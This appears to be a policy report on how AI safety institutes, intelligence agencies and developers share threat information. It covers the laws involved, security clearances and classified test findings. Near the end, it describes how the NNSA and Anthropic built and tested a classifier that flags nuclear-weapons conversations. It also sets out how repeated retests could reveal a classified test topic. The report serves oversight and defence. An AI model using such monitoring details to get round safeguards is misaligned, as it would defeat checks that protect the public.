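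Under the EU treaties, each member state is solely responsible for its own national security. The AI Act also exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. No member state has to supply information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests. The EU has a small intelligence analysis centre, but it relies largely on what national agencies choose to send.

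So the Office can compel a developer to report what a model did, but a national agency that knows which hostile group is using the model may withhold that information. Any information the Office gets about attackers will come mostly from companies, public reports and whatever member states volunteer.

An agency would also have reason to hesitate before volunteering secret intelligence. The Commission must give its reasons when it fines a company, and the company can challenge the fine in court, where secret evidence would be hard to use without exposing it. An agency could more safely suggest that the Office examine a particular model's hacking capabilities. The Office could then use its own powers to gather evidence that it can show to the company and a judge.

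INESIA could be one route for such hints, because it supports the AI Act and ANSSI is a member. It could pass on general lessons from attacks in France without identifying victims or sources, though these would reflect the knowledge of only one of the EU's 27 countries.

The EU's cyber agency, ENISA, has begun testing models itself. Clubic's *L'agence de cybersécurité européenne teste les "dangereux" Claude Mythos 5* reports that ENISA got OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra about a week after its launch on 3 September 2026. ENISA got access to Mythos 5 the same month, five months after Anthropic's original Mythos announcement. Clubic presents this as an early use of Article 55 of the AI Act, but that article sets duties for developers, and the Commission's power to examine models is in Article 92. The Commission did not say whether political pressure had secured the access, so it may have been voluntary,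 like UK AISI's.

### Agreements between institutes

Britain and the United States signed the first agreement of this kind on 1 April 2024. Their institutes planned to share information about models' abilities and risks, run at least one joint test on a publicly available model and explore staff exchanges. Later that year the institutes jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, and published the results. The developers gave both institutes access, so the institutes could compare unclassified findings without an intelligence agency's consent.

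The agreement did not bind the White House, which in September 2026 asked companies to withhold new models from UK AISI until American officials had tested them. Washington had already shown in June that it could quickly cut off other countries, when it ordered Anthropic to let no foreign national use Mythos. The company took the model offline until the administration lifted the ban at the end of the month, according to AFP's *Mistral dernier d'un classement sur la gestion des risques IA*. Canada had announced its access on 2 June, and on 24 June the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2026) still listed Project Glasswing among its activities without mentioning an interruption.

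Britain has since signed agreements with Canada (May 2024) and Australia (May 2026). Solomon renewed the Canadian agreement in London on 13 October 2026. The British and Canadian institutes will exchange findings on models' abilities and explore staff exchanges and coordinated tests, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026).

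The statement also promises better information sharing, "including through appropriate Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting". The Five Eyes are the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, whose intelligence partnership grew out of a 1946 British-American agreement on intercepted communications. Security agencies run most of the partnership's channels, so a sensitive warning from UK AISI might reach the Canadian institute through GCHQ and CSE. This route takes longer and lets the security agencies decide whether to pass the warning on, but it saves two small institutes from building their own secure network.

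### The international network

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began work in November 2024. Its ten members are the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and four of the Five Eyes countries. In the network's mission statement, they promised to share research and test results "as appropriate", which left each government to decide what to hold back.

At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the members dropped "safety" from the network's name, making it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK became its coordinator, according to the UK Government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. AISI says the change reflects a new focus on the science of testing. Members also have national aims. NIST (2026) wrote in February that CAISI would "continue to advocate for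 U.S. interests" in the network's discussions.

The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the first guidance for outside testers, which the network completed in July 2026. The guidance covers choosing tests, making results comparable and getting a model to perform as well as it can. In an accompanying post, the Canadian institute argued that testers should publish their aims and methods but withhold dangerous test questions and details of successful attacks on safeguards.

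This work is about methods rather than hostile groups. The ten members have no known common system for handling secrets, so they could hardly share much about such groups. The methods can still improve secret work, because an institute that learns how to get a model's best performance on public tasks can use the same technique at home on classified ones.

Six governments have tried to get warnings from companies directly. In November 2026 Canada, France, Bahrain, Finland, Norway and the Netherlands joined ten AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, in signing the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Scott (2026) reports in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* that the companies agreed to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut systems down when things go wrong. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign,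 and Scott found it unclear how anyone would enforce the promises.

### Joint advice from cyber agencies

Cyber agencies have worked together across borders for longer. On 22 June 2026 the five countries' agencies issued a statement, which the Australian Signals Directorate summarises as a warning that AI is increasing cyber risk. Two days later the Canadian Cyber Centre issued its own advice, warning that frontier models help attackers find and exploit flaws much faster, in some cases cutting the time defenders have from days or weeks to hours.

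Such advice also circulates outside the Five Eyes. For the Paris AI summit in February 2025, ANSSI published an analysis of cyber risks to AI systems with 19 foreign partners. ANSSI's *Développer la confiance dans l'IA* (2025) lists Germany's cyber agency, the BSI, and Canada's Cyber Centre among them. The other three members of INESIA also contributed, so France's testers and its cyber agency worked on the same document.

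This advice is public, so any institute can use it. Many governments have endorsed it by signing, but their signatures may not be separate confirmations, since the governments could be relying on the same original source (circular reporting).

### How a secret can stop at the national agency

Originator control, the supplier's right to decide who else may see a secret, can leave an institute knowing less than agencies of its own government. The following example is invented because no real case involving an AI institute is publicly known.

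Suppose the NSA intercepts messages showing that a hostile group has retrained an open-weight model to attack the controllers in power stations. It sends the report to CSE, its Canadian counterpart, on condition that CSE not share it further without the NSA's consent. Meanwhile, the Canadian institute is testing the original model. All 40 of its hacking tasks involve office networks. The model does badly on them, so the institute drafts a public report that calls the risk low.

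CSE's analysts read the draft and realise it is misleading. They cannot tell the institute why, even if its director has the right clearance, because the NSA agreed to share the report only with CSE. They could suggest adding tests on industrial equipment, but a perceptive tester might guess the reason. If the NSA's conditions allowed it, CSE could download the model and run those tests itself. It might then be able to share the results with the institute, but not the fact that someone was already preparing an attack.

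CSE can also ask the NSA for consent or for a tearline. The NSA may take weeks to answer, or refuse because the group would realise that someone was reading its messages. But without the right to refuse, the NSA might not have sent the report to Canada.

Suppose the Canadian institute now compares results with UK AISI, which ran similar tests and also found little risk. Suppose too that GCHQ received the NSA's report under the same condition. Their agreement might make the two institutes more confident, while the signals intelligence agencies of both countries knew that the tests had missed the danger.

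## What law permits or limits the sharing?

An institute might exchange secret reports with an intelligence agency, but it also holds companies' confidential data and sometimes details of their users. Ministers set up UK AISI, and the Commerce Department set up CAISI, without a statute describing what either may share with an intelligence agency. General laws on secrecy, privacy and surveillance apply instead, and most of them are older than the institutes. In Britain, one broad and permanent provision covers most of the sharing. The American rules are narrower and more scattered, and the law that protects companies when they report cyber threats was due to expire on 11 December 2026.

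An invented case shows how the rules work. A developer notices an account asking its model for help shutting down a water company's pumps. The developer links the account to a foreign state through its internet addresses and working hours, and decides to tell the AI institute. The developer's draft report contains the account holder's email address, the requests, the names of four of the water company's engineers the user had asked about, and the name of a stranger whose stolen bank card paid for the subscription.

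### Britain: what the agencies are for

British agencies may obtain and disclose information only for the functions Parliament has given them. Under the Security Service Act 1989, MI5 protects national security, in particular against espionage, terrorism, sabotage and the agents of foreign powers. It also protects the country's economic well-being against threats from abroad and supports the police against serious crime.

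The Intelligence Services Act 1994 gives GCHQ two functions. The first is to intercept or interfere with communications and equipment and supply the resulting information, but only for national security, for the UK's economic well-being in relation to the actions or intentions of people abroad, or against serious crime. The second is to advise on cryptography and the protection of information. Those three limits do not apply to this advice, which GCHQ may give to the government and, where it thinks fit, to any organisation or the public, in Britain or elsewhere. The second function covers most of the NCSC's work, such as reviewing the design of a practice network for UK AISI or telling an American developer how to protect its models.

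The directors of GCHQ and MI5 must ensure that their agencies obtain and disclose only the information their functions require. The water company case easily meets this requirement, since a foreign state's plan to stop the pumps is sabotage and a threat to national security.

### The section 19 gateway

Section 19 of the Counter-Terrorism Act 2008 allows any person to disclose information to MI5, GCHQ or MI6 (which gathers intelligence abroad) for the exercise of any of their functions. "Any person" includes a company, so the developer could go to GCHQ without involving the institute. The section does not require disclosure, so the institute may decline a request.

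Under HMRC's *Information Disclosure Guide*, the tax authority can give an agency the information it requests after "a basic explanation" of why the agency needs it. Before 2008, immigration, statistics and anti-terrorism law contained separate, narrower gateways. The government's explanatory notes to the Counter-Terrorism Act 2008 say that the Act's general gateway made them unnecessary.

In Britain, a confidentiality agreement with a developer would not make it unlawful for UK AISI to use the gateway. Under English law, a body that accepts information knowing it to be confidential may not normally pass it on without permission, but a disclosure under section 19 does not breach any obligation of confidence, or any other restriction on disclosure, "however imposed". UK AISI could therefore give GCHQ the developer's report, or unpublished test results for its next model, if one of GCHQ's functions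 called for it. The developer could then stop cooperating. If the agreement were under Californian law, a court there might take a different view.

The law is less clear on sharing a copy of the model itself. Section 19 removes restrictions on disclosing information, but it does not clearly override copyright or the terms on which a developer lets testers run its software.

Section 19 also lets GCHQ use information it obtained for one function in connection with any other. If a developer tells the NCSC about a flaw to get advice on fixing it, the part of GCHQ that collects foreign intelligence may use the same report. GCHQ has published how it decides whether to disclose software flaws or keep them for its own use, but that process is a policy rather than a legal limit, so a developer that wanted a firmer barrier would have to negotiate one.

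### Personal data in Britain

The gateway overrides confidentiality but not data protection law. UK AISI needs a lawful basis for handling personal data, which its public duties can provide. It may share only the personal data that is relevant and necessary, but it does not have to remove every name.

The account holder's email address and requests identify the suspected attacker, so UK AISI can share them with GCHQ. It can probably share the engineers' names too, because the attacker may try to deceive them next, and GCHQ or the NCSC could warn them. The card owner's name is harder to justify, so UK AISI should leave it out unless GCHQ needs it to trace the payment.

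If the same law covers the developer's service, the developer has to satisfy it before writing to the institute. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made this easier by recognising national security and crime prevention as legitimate reasons to use personal data, so a company no longer has to weigh them against the individual's interests.

The national security exemption in section 26 of the Data Protection Act 2018 also lifts many duties where this is required to safeguard national security, so the institute would not have to tell the account holder that GCHQ had his details. A minister can sign a certificate that is conclusive evidence the exemption is needed, though an affected person can challenge it before a tribunal. The institute still needs a lawful basis, and officials must be able to connect the exemption to the data in question. They could not use it to excuse sending the card owner's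 name by mistake. GCHQ's own handling of personal data falls under a separate part of the Act, which has a similar exemption.

### What GCHQ may send back

GCHQ may disclose information only for its own functions or for criminal proceedings. MI5 may also disclose information to prevent or detect serious crime, and MI6 in the interests of national security. GCHQ's functions already cover both purposes, so the difference matters less than it seems. For example, GCHQ could lawfully tell UK AISI that an account belongs to a known sabotage group, or suggest testing a model on the controllers that run water pumps.

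If GCHQ obtained the information from intercepted messages, the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 requires it to keep the number of readers and copies to the minimum necessary. Unauthorised disclosure of intercepted material, or even of the existence of a warrant, can lead to up to five years in prison.

The Official Secrets Act 1989 covers intelligence more generally, with a maximum sentence of two years. For GCHQ and MI5 staff, any unauthorised disclosure about security or intelligence is an offence. For other civil servants, including UK AISI's, the disclosure must be damaging or involve information of a kind likely to cause damage. The government can put an individual under the stricter rule by notifying them, and might do so for a tester who regularly works with GCHQ's reports. Neither rule has a public interest defence.

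The Act can also apply to a developer's employee who receives a warning in confidence and then makes a damaging disclosure. It mostly does not apply to a foreign employee who does this abroad. When the NCSC warns an American company, it relies on the company's promise to keep the warning confidential.

### What Britain may publish

UK AISI could publish a finding that the model is good at attacking pump controllers if it left out anything that came from GCHQ or that the developer shared in confidence, but it could not safely mention the account.

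A journalist could request information about the sharing from UK AISI under the Freedom of Information Act 2000, which does not apply to GCHQ. Section 23 exempts any information that came directly or indirectly from the intelligence agencies or relates to them. This exemption is absolute, so the institute does not have to consider whether publication would be in the public interest. It can also usually refuse to confirm whether it holds such information. Section 24 exempts other information when national security requires it, but the institute must weigh the public interest in secrecy against the public interest in release.

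A note of a phone call with the NCSC is therefore exempt, even if it contains nothing sensitive. To withhold its own test results, the institute must rely on section 24 or another exemption, such as those for information received in confidence and for commercial interests. Sending the results to GCHQ probably does not make them exempt under section 23, but the accompanying email would be. As UK AISI and GCHQ do more work together, more of the institute's files will fall under the absolute exemption in section 23.

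### America: the limits on the NSA

Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan signed in 1981 and later presidents amended, sets out what each American intelligence agency does. The order lets the NSA collect, keep and share information about "U.S. persons" only under procedures that the Attorney General has approved. The term covers citizens, permanent residents and most companies incorporated in the United States. In an American version of the case, the developer, the water company and the engineers would have this protection, while the foreign account holder normally would not.

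NSA reports usually replace a U.S. person's name with a description such as "a U.S. company". This protects the developer's privacy but could mislead CAISI. If the developer had written to both NSA and CAISI about a plot, CAISI might later receive an NSA report of a plot detected by "a U.S. company" and mistake it for a second case.

Surveillance law limits how the NSA can follow up. The NSA generally needs an order from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court to target someone inside the United States. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act allows it to collect the communications of foreigners abroad from American service providers without an individual warrant. Macon (2026) reported in *Himes, GOP Senators Push To Slip FISA Spy Powers Into NDAA*, an article for the privacy campaign site Reclaim The Net, that section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026 but collection was continuing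 under the court's annual certifications. At a July hearing, a senator asked about an end date of 16 March 2027. The NSA could probably still use section 702 to read the account holder's emails in December, if an American company held them.

On the day section 702 lapsed, President Trump signed a memorandum on protecting the computer systems that the government uses for military and intelligence work. The White House's *National Policy for the Cybersecurity of National Security Systems* (2026) allows the NSA Director to collaborate on that task with NIST, CISA, companies and universities. The NSA therefore has written permission to work with NIST, CAISI's parent body, but the policy doesn't create a general legal route for passing on developers' secrets.

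The nearest American counterpart to section 19 is in the National Security Act of 1947, which gives the Director of National Intelligence access to national security intelligence that any federal department collects, except where the law provides otherwise. It is debatable whether a developer's voluntary report to CAISI is intelligence that the Commerce Department has "collected".

### How the report reaches the American government

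The main law on reporting is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 ("CISA 2015"). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act Expires* (2025) distinguishes it from the 2018 law that created the agency called CISA. The 2015 Act lets companies share signs of a cyber threat with the government and with one another. It protects them from lawsuits and competition law and exempts the information from federal and state disclosure rules, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026).

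The 2015 Act also overrides other laws that might stop a company from sharing. The most relevant is the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which restricts what companies that store or carry the public's communications may voluntarily give the government. Lawyers have not settled whether the 1986 law covers conversations with an AI model, but while the 2015 Act is in force, a developer can report a cyber threat either way.

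Before sharing, the developer must remove personal information that it knows is not directly related to the threat. The Congressional Research Service's summary of this duty leaves out the "not directly related" limit. The account holder's email address is directly related, so it can stay. The card owner's name should probably come out. The engineers' names usually should too, because knowing who the intended victims are does not help other companies recognise the attacker. Companies that are unsure can consult DHS and DOJ's *Guidance to Assist Non-Federal Entities to Share Cyber Threat Indicators* (2024).

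Also, a company that sends a report electronically generally has to use the Department of Homeland Security's system to be protected from lawsuits. The department passes the reports to several other departments, including Commerce (CAISI's parent) and Defense (the NSA's parent). A developer that only emailed its report to CAISI would keep the exemption from disclosure but could lose the protection from lawsuits.

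The government may use information it receives under the Act only for listed purposes, which include protecting computer systems, identifying the source of a threat, preventing death or serious harm, and prosecuting certain crimes. It may not use the information to regulate the company's lawful activities. The NSA could therefore use the report to look for the people behind the account, but it would have less freedom than Britain's GCHQ, which can use such a report for any of its functions.

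The 2015 Act covers only threats to computer systems and the information on them, so a developer reporting a user who asked how to make a nerve agent would have none of its protections. The Stored Communications Act lets a company alert the government if it believes in good faith that an emergency involves danger of death or serious injury, but a vague early request might not qualify. In Britain, Section 19 covers both cyberattacks and chemical attacks.

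### From CAISI to the NSA, and back

Suppose the developer had written only to CAISI. The Privacy Act of 1974 restricts when an agency can disclose records about citizens and permanent residents that it files and looks up by name. CAISI could pass such a record to the NSA with the person's consent or under an exception, such as a "routine use" that it had announced in the Federal Register. The Act would not protect the foreign account holder, and it would protect the engineers only if CAISI kept files under their names.

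The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose companies' confidential business information unless the law authorises it, punishable by up to a year in prison and the loss of their job. The Act clearly covers leaks to a rival or the press. Passing information to another agency for official business is less of a risk, particularly if the developer has agreed to it. The wording of CAISI's agreements therefore matters more than that of UK AISI's.

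The NSA could discuss what it knew about the group with CAISI staff who had the right clearance. The developer might learn less. The 2015 Act requires agencies to have procedures for sharing both classified and unclassified threat information with companies. The government's automated system sends out technical warning signs, such as malicious website addresses. The Congressional Research Service notes that some of these signs come from classified programmes even though the signs are unclassified. An address from an intercepted message could therefore reach the developer and the water company without an explanation of how the NSA found it.

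A journalist who asked CAISI for the report would probably get little. The Freedom of Information Act exempts properly classified information, confidential commercial information and anything that another statute protects. Those statutes include the 2015 Act and a 1959 law under which the government does not have to disclose the NSA's activities. The Congressional Research Service also observed that CAISI's agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency about the tests.

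None of these laws stops CAISI from publishing its own unclassified tests with the companies' secrets removed. White House officials stopped that in June 2026 with an instruction, which officials could lift without asking Congress.

### Is the 2015 Act still in force?

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 was in force in the first days of December 2026, with about a week left to run. Congress wrote it to last until 30 September 2025, then let its protections lapse from 1 October to 12 November 2025 and again from 31 January to 3 February 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). The next renewal ran to the end of September. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* that a short-term funding package would move the expiry date to 11 December.

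In July the House of Representatives passed a defence bill that would extend the Act through 2035 and add a definition of AI, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. The Senate had not taken up its own version. Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible for the Act, has refused to allow a long renewal unless it also bars officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). In early December, negotiators were discussing another funding measure that would last into late March, according to The Ritz Herald's *Congress Clears Major Energy Permitting Overhaul as Shutdown Talks Continue*, which does not mention the Act. Earlier extensions came in funding bills, so another short one was plausible.

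Companies that shared information during the gaps may not be protected. *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*, a post on the law firm Wiley's blog, describes the February renewal as retroactive to 30 September 2025. But Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026* notes that the February law simply changed the expiry date. Roll Call reports that one of the Senate bills had a special provision to make the protections retroactive, which would have been unnecessary if any renewal did so automatically. A court might read the new date as closing the gaps, but a company deciding whether to report a threat in October 2025 could not have counted on that.

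A lapse in the law does not forbid sharing. The government kept its automated system running in 2025, as Bloomberg Government's *Federal Cyber Tip-Sharing Platform to Stay Online if Law Lapses* (2025) said it would. In MeriTalk's *Shutdown Leaves Cyber Info Sharing in Legal Limbo Experts Warn*, a former official said that information companies had already shared stayed protected and that agencies could still issue alerts under other powers. The former official added that companies with new incidents would have to consult their lawyers before sharing. In the water company case, consulting lawyers could take longer than the attack.

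There is little evidence of actual harm. Michael Daniel, whose Cyber Threat Alliance helps companies share information about attacks, told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change", though the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from joining in. His members already share regularly, so they are probably the companies least affected. According to Bureaucracy Times, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported in November that experts see uncertainty about liability as a major reason companies are reluctant to share information about AI tools.

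The experts also said that AI-specific threats are difficult to report because the Act is old. Daniel thinks its definitions could already cover much of what is needed for AI, but would like Congress to add threats such as distillation attacks. This problem does not affect the water company report, since a request for help breaking into pump controls describes an ordinary cyber threat. It might affect a report that a rival was copying a model through thousands of apparently normal questions.

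### What a change of government could undo

The formal basis of each arrangement determines how easily a new government could change it.

| Arrangement | Basis | Who could end it |
|---|---|---|
| Section 19 gateway and the UK freedom of information exemptions | Statutes with no expiry date | Parliament |
| UK AISI and its links with GCHQ | Ministers' decisions | Ministers |
| Pre-release tests in both countries | Voluntary agreements with developers | Either side, subject to the terms |
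| CAISI and the TRAINS Taskforce | Decisions of the executive branch | The president or the Commerce Secretary |
| NSA rules on information about U.S. persons | Largely Executive Order 12333 | The president, within the limits of the Constitution and surveillance statutes |
| The NSA's classified benchmark and the terms it offers developers | Executive Order 14409 | The president |
| Protection for American companies that report cyber threats | The 2015 Act | Congress, by doing nothing |

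American presidents often rescind earlier presidents' orders. President Biden's main order on AI lasted less than 15 months before President Trump rescinded it on his first day back in office. Trump's June memorandum on government computer systems cancelled a 1990 directive that five presidents, including Trump in his first term, had left in place. Executive Order 12333 has lasted even longer, so a rule can last without being a statute. But a developer that lends a model under Executive Order 14409 relies on confidentiality terms that the next president could rewrite, and the order gives the developer no right to enforce those terms in court.

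In Britain, a new prime minister would not need to ask Parliament before closing UK AISI or forbidding it to use the section 19 gateway. GCHQ would still have any information it had already received, and could use it for any of its functions for as long as it had a lawful reason to keep it.

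## How do clearances and classified findings work in practice?

Even when the law lets an intelligence agency share classified information with an AI institute, someone at the institute must have the clearance to read it. Few experts on frontier models are likely to have that clearance. When the institute's own tests produce a classified result, its staff must find a way to warn the developer without revealing it.

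### Who can get a clearance

UK AISI normally hires researchers without a high clearance. It can hire people of almost any nationality for technical posts and sponsor their visas, according to its *Careers* page. For a post studying how well people can monitor AI models, it asked for only a baseline check before appointment but strongly preferred candidates eligible for a counter-terrorist check, according to its 2026 *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* notice.

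Posts that involve secrets have stricter rules. The AI Security Institute's *Research Scientist* notice for the chemical and biological team requires Developed Vetting, which it describes as "largely restricted to UK nationals". Another post at the institute, *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness*, listed on IT Jobs Watch, requires clearance one level lower and a willingness to undergo Developed Vetting.

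| Check | What it allows | Usual condition | Example of a post |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK baseline standard | Starting work | Right to work in the UK | Model transparency researcher |
| UK Counter Terrorist Check | Unescorted access to sites at risk of attack, or work near public figures | 2 years' UK residence | Preferred for the same post |
| UK Security Check | Regular access to Secret material | 2 years' UK residence | Strategic awareness researcher |
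| UK Developed Vetting | Regular access to Top Secret material | 10 years' UK residence | Chemical and biological researcher |
| US Top Secret with SCI | Top Secret material and tightly held intelligence | US citizenship | Specialist in offensive hacking |

SCI stands for sensitive compartmented information, which is mostly intelligence that could reveal how an agency collects it. Britain also has an enhanced Security Check, which allows occasional, controlled access to Top Secret material but is available only for agreed posts, according to the government's *National security vetting clearance levels*. The enhanced check would suit a tester who occasionally needed to read a GCHQ report.

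A foreign researcher who moves to London can start testing models at once, but usually has to wait two years to see Secret material and ten to see Top Secret material. Someone who meets the ten-year condition in December 2026 must have arrived in 2016, before researchers published the neural network design behind today's chatbots.

CAISI's rules are stricter. NIST required US citizenship for an AI research scientist post at CAISI in December 2025. CAISI's notices for a hacking specialist and for a *Biologist lead large language model chemical biological security evaluations* both require applicants to already have a Top Secret clearance with SCI access. This largely limits the two posts to people who have worked for the armed forces, an intelligence agency or one of their contractors. NIST also reports a severe shortage of candidates in the hacking notice.

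CAISI's notice for a member of technical staff, who would evaluate American and foreign models, lists no clearance requirement. The hacking specialist's duties include matching tests to the techniques of real attackers and briefing senior officials on the results. With a clearance, the specialist can read the intelligence and tell colleagues what to change in a test, but colleagues without one may have to take the advice without hearing the reasons.

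### How long vetting takes

In the first three months of 2026, American agencies took an average of 148 days to vet people for high-risk posts, including those that require a Top Secret clearance, against a target of 75 days. Vetting for moderate-risk posts, including those that require a Secret clearance, took an average of 85 days against a target of 40. These averages, from the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026), leave out the slowest tenth of cases.

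The background investigation takes up much of that time. From April to June, it averaged 82 days for high-risk posts and 57 for moderate-risk posts. Excluding the slowest tenth of cases, the averages were 67 and 49 days, down from 157 and 68 in the summer of 2025.

Those figures may not be exact. The council's companion document, *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026), says the same averages had fallen to 60 and 40 days, without explaining the difference. *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), had already identified significant problems with the reliability of clearance data. In February 2026 GAO also reported that initial Top Secret clearances had taken longer and longer between the 2022 and 2025 financial years, so the recent improvement started from a poor baseline.

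About 80% of American recruits start work on a preliminary decision before their vetting is complete, though the council had data from only about half of agencies. A new CAISI employee could probably run unclassified tests while vetting continues. People who already have a clearance can move between parts of the Department of War in about two days. If a transfer to the Commerce Department is nearly as fast, CAISI saves months by hiring people with clearances, but it has far fewer applicants to choose from.

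Britain publishes less about vetting times. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into the performance of UK Security Vetting* (2023) gave targets of 25 days for the Counter Terrorist Check and Security Check, and 95 days for Developed Vetting. The vetting service met the Developed Vetting target in only 7% of cases in April 2022 and in 54% that November. Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, said in a written answer, *United Kingdom Security Vetting* (2025), that the service was meeting all its targets. He gave no average times when another question asked for them (*Vetting*, 2025), and in April 2026 he said that the government does not disclose detailed performance data (*Defence*, 2026). If the old targets still apply, most Developed Vetting takes no more than about three months.

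Australia publishes how long security clearances take. Its vetting agency, AGSVA, reported in November 2026 that clearances for access to Secret material had taken 70 days over the previous 12 months, which was its target.

Vetting someone for access to Top Secret material usually takes much longer than the 30 days that the US government may have with a new model under Executive Order 14409. An institute that finds halfway through a test that it needs another expert on nerve agents cannot get one cleared in time. It must already have cleared staff or borrow them from another agency.

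### From a dangerous answer to a warning

Suppose CAISI asks a new model 60 questions about making a chemical weapon. One answer includes a way around a problem that usually stops amateurs. CAISI's chemist thinks the method would work but isn't sure, so she asks a government laboratory that has done classified research on the subject. A scientist there says it would.

The scientist's grade is the most sensitive part of the result. The model's suggestion came from a commercial product and perhaps, indirectly, from published papers, but the scientist drew on secret research to confirm it, and that confirmation would save an attacker from having to test the suggestion.

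The basic American rules for classifying information come from Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009. Only officials with specific authority can classify new information, and they must be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure could do. If they have significant doubt about whether it needs to be classified, they are supposed to leave it unclassified. Most officials instead follow guides that record earlier decisions. If a laboratory's guide lists a technical step as Secret, for example, staff who describe that step in their notes must mark them Secret. In Britain, the person who creates a document normally chooses its marking, based on the harm that disclosure would cause.

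The chemist can no longer discuss the result with uncleared colleagues who helped run the test. To warn the developer, she drafts a tearline that leaves out the question, the answer and the laboratory's research, and asks the laboratory to approve it. The final version says that the developer's model gives significant help with one stage of making a chemical agent, and recommends stronger safeguards on pesticide chemistry.

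If the developer blocks every question about pesticide chemistry, it will turn away farmers and students, but if it blocks only those that look worst to its own staff, it may miss the one that worried the laboratory. It can send CAISI a revised model and ask whether it passes, but each reply reveals a little of the classified finding.

Suppose the developer can list 1,000 topics that the secret question might concern. It blocks 500 of them and asks for a retest. The result shows which half contains the topic. Each retest can halve the list again, so about ten could identify the topic. A developer acting in good faith would not try this, but a thief who stole its test records might be able to work out the topic. CAISI could reduce the risk by limiting retests or by reporting one score for many questions, but either would make it harder for the developer to find the right fix.

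A developer's employee with a clearance could hear the full explanation but could not repeat it to the uncleared engineers who have to change the model.

### When unclassified pieces add up to a secret

Under Executive Order 13526, officials can classify a collection of unclassified facts if it reveals a connection that the separate facts do not and that connection itself qualifies for classification. British officials must also consider whether a collection is more sensitive than its parts.

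Suppose CAISI divides an attack on a water company into four stages and writes an unclassified report on each of three models. Model A can complete the first two stages, model B only the third, and model C only the fourth. Each report is reassuring by itself, because no model can carry out the whole attack alone. But someone who reads all three learns which model to use for each stage.

An official could classify a table that combined the results, but if CAISI had already published the three reports, anyone could rebuild the table from them. Someone therefore has to spot the problem before the last report comes out, and a tester who studies only one model may miss it.

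AI models make such problems more common, because a user can ask a model to assemble scattered public facts into one answer. Under the order, officials cannot classify an answer that a private user gets from a commercial model, because the order covers only information that the government owns or controls, or that was produced for it.

### Why nuclear weapons information is different

American law treats information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment it exists until an official decides to release it. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 calls this information restricted data, a category that covers the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons and the production of the material that fuels them. The Energy Department holds that the rule applies even to information that private citizens work out for themselves.

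In 1979 a US judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about how the hydrogen bomb works, even though its author had no clearance and had worked from unclassified sources and interviews. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information, so the higher courts never decided whether the Constitution allows such a ban.

How the law applies to an AI model is also unsettled. If a model correctly described a secret nuclear weapon design, its answer might be restricted data even though no person had written it. A company that tried hard to get such answers could end up with nuclear secrets on the computers of uncleared employees, who would have no way of telling which answers were right. The Energy Department also has its own clearance, called Q, for the most sensitive nuclear material, so a CAISI employee's Top Secret clearance would not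 be enough by itself. Developers therefore need the department's help to test for nuclear risks properly.

### The nuclear classifier

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, began testing Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment. NNSA staff tried to get the model to help with misuse, such as developing weapons, and later tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

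After a year of tests, NNSA and Anthropic began to build a safeguard, which they announced in August 2025. According to Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI*, NNSA staff used what they had learned to write a list of indicators that separate worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. They wrote the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's team to read it and use it without knowing the weapons secrets behind it.

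Anthropic's staff turned the list into a classifier, a program that labels conversations as concerning or benign. The NNSA could not show them its classified material for testing, and they had to protect their users' conversations, so they used example prompts from the NNSA to generate artificial ones. The test set had more than 300 prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk of nuclear weapons*. The NNSA checked whether the classifier had labelled them correctly, Anthropic refined it, and they repeated the process.

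NNSA staff used secret knowledge to shape the classifier twice, when they chose the indicators and when they checked the labels. Neither step required them to explain why a particular phrase or combination of subjects was dangerous.

In the test, the classifier caught 94.8% of the prompts about nuclear weapons and flagged none of the benign ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were right. Anthropic concluded that the classifier would probably not flag legitimate discussions.

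The test was too small to support that conclusion. Since the classifier's only errors were missed weapons prompts, the three percentages imply that nearly three-quarters of the prompts were about weapons. In a set of 300, about 80 would have been benign. A classifier that wrongly flags almost 4% of benign conversations would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none in a sample of 80.

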